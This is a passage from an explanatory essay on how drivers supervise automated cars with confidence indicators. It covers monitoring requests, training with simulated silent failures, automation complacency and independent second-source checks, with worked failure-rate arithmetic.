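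Still, 35 of the 38 drivers caught a failure that came without a takeover request, whereas the Iowa drivers caught 2 in 120. The monitoring request probably helped, since it got people to look up. But the 38 drivers had also braked for pedestrians at four zebra crossings earlier in the session, and a person in front of the car is a clearer sign of danger than a slow drift. Lu and colleagues did not test a failure without either alert, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the monitoring request.

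The design helps when the confidence reading is falsely high, because a monitoring request can come from a map and the car's position instead of the cameras and radar that have to detect pedestrians. The driver therefore still gets the alert if a camera misses a pedestrian. But the map gives no alert if a child runs out between parked cars far from any crossing. Between crossings, Lu's drivers looked at the road only about 18% of the time, roughly the same as on the drive without monitoring requests.

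Drivers may also stop responding if most alerts require no action, a problem Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019) raise in *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*. In Lu's main drives, two in five crossings had pedestrians, but most crossings on a real trip might be empty. If a commute passed forty crossings, twelve-second requests would take up eight minutes of it, almost all for empty crossings.

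Carsten and Martens doubted that drivers would put up with a car that alternated between letting them look away and asking them to watch. Lu's participants did not seem to mind. Of the 38, 31 preferred the system with monitoring requests, and they rated their workload lower with it. But each drive lasted only about 14 minutes, and people might feel differently after a month.

### Training with silent failures

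Drivers could learn that a confident reading can be wrong before they encounter a wrong one on the road. The best evidence that this works comes from process control. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested engineering students who supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. A computer aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

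Afterwards everyone worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard that failures were possible, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. The trained students had also checked the system more during quiet periods, requesting information about 19 times a minute instead of 14.

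When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the gap had almost disappeared, with 22% and 18% overlooking the fault. The untrained students had apparently learned the same lesson from the first miss. Drivers can also learn from a real failure, but they may crash, so there is good reason to have them experience their first failure in a simulator.

The lesson did not carry over to other kinds of failure. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it, with no difference between the groups. One in five of those who accepted it had looked at all the information needed to reject it, so incomplete checking was not the only problem. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which wrong diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more carefully, but did not make them check more when the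 aid was silent.

This suggests that training with a confidence indicator has to include failures that occur while the reading is high. Drivers who had practised only with false yellow readings might still trust green but learn to doubt yellow, and so be less likely to respond to a real warning.

To learn from a failure, people also have to notice it, and many of the Iowa drivers may not have. Bahner's students had to record every fault, and after each 20-minute training unit the experimenter told them how well they had detected the faults. A driving course could give similar feedback by stopping after each silent failure and replaying it, showing the bar still green as the car leaves its lane.

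Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The conclusion about complacency is consistent with Bahner's result, because practice with an aid that always works is very different from practice with one that fails. The conclusion about bias fits the 74% who accepted the wrong diagnosis.

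In a later experiment, *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. Bad experiences with the aid had the stronger effects. This is encouraging for training, but an owner may see thousands of correct green readings before the first false one. Bahner's students took the test on the same day as their training with the aid, so their results do not show whether the lesson lasts for years.

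### Checking the indicator independently

A car could also compare its confidence reading with a second source and warn the driver when they disagree. For example, a map might show a sharp bend where the camera reports a straight road. On the *Royal Majesty*, the Loran-C receiver could have been that second source, but nothing on the bridge automatically compared it with the GPS.

Bainbridge's question about who notices a broken alarm also applies to the second source. It too can be wrong without any sign of it, so designers would need a third source to check it, a fourth to check the third, and so on. Adding layers would be pointless if only a perfect checker could make the indicator safe.

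But a layer doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. It only has to catch some of the failures that the others miss. Let *c* be the chance that the second source misses a failure that the indicator has already missed. With *f* as the car's failure rate and *m* as the indicator's miss rate, the rate of failures without any warning is:

*f* × *m* × *c*

Suppose, as before, that the car fails on one trip in 1,000 and the indicator misses 10% of those failures. With only the indicator, the car fails without warning on one trip in 10,000. Adding a second source reduces this to one in 100,000 if *c* is 0.1, but only to about one in 11,000 if *c* is 0.9 because both sources use the same camera. If the sources share all their inputs and errors, *c* is 1 and the second source doesn't help.

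The second source's overall miss rate can therefore mislead. The source might catch 90% of all failures but only 10% of those the indicator misses, if faded lane lines cause most of the misses for both. Engineers need to test it specifically on the indicator's false high readings. These are rare, so engineers may have to create them, for example by covering lane lines on a test track.

The driver is another layer of protection, and adding a second source may lead the driver to watch the road less. If a driver who watches the road catches 70% of the failures that the indicator misses, 3 in every 100,000 trips end in an uncaught failure. If the driver stops watching once the second source is added, the figure falls to 1 in 100,000 when *c* is 0.1 but rises to 5 in 100,000 when *c* is 0.5. The second source more than makes up for the driver not watching only if *c* is below 0.3, though it helps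 at any value below 1 if the driver keeps watching.

A simpler remedy for an indicator that has lost its power or data is to make the failure noticeable, for example with a timer that sounds an alarm unless the indicator resets it every second. The timer and alarm need their own power supply, or one blown fuse could disable them along with the indicator, as happened with the take-off warning and its "fail" light. The alarm also has to be harder to miss than the brief chirp of the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver.

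A timer can't detect when an indicator is working normally but giving the wrong answer. The model that mistakes a strip of tar for a lane line still has power and fresh images, so it would keep resetting the timer every second while the bar stayed green.

More caution also brings more false alarms. Suppose the indicator and the second source each give a false alarm on 5% of trouble-free trips, independently of each other, and the car warns the driver whenever either one signals doubt. The driver then gets a false alarm on 9.75% of trouble-free trips. If *c* is 0.1, only 1% of failures come without a warning, but just one warning in 99 precedes a real failure, compared with one in 57 for the indicator alone. Designers face the same trade-off if they make a single indicator turn yellow at a lower level of doubt.

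Whether the second source is worth adding depends on how drivers respond to the extra false alarms. With the indicator alone, 10% of failures come without a warning. If drivers rescue 95% of the signalled failures, another 4.5% go uncaught, for a total of 14.5%. Adding the second source reduces that total as long as drivers still rescue more than about 86% of signalled failures. In Tijerina's experiment, false notices did most harm when drivers could not see the cause. A warning that also points to its cause, such as a faded stretch of lane line, might therefore keep drivers responding through more false alarms than a yellow bar could.
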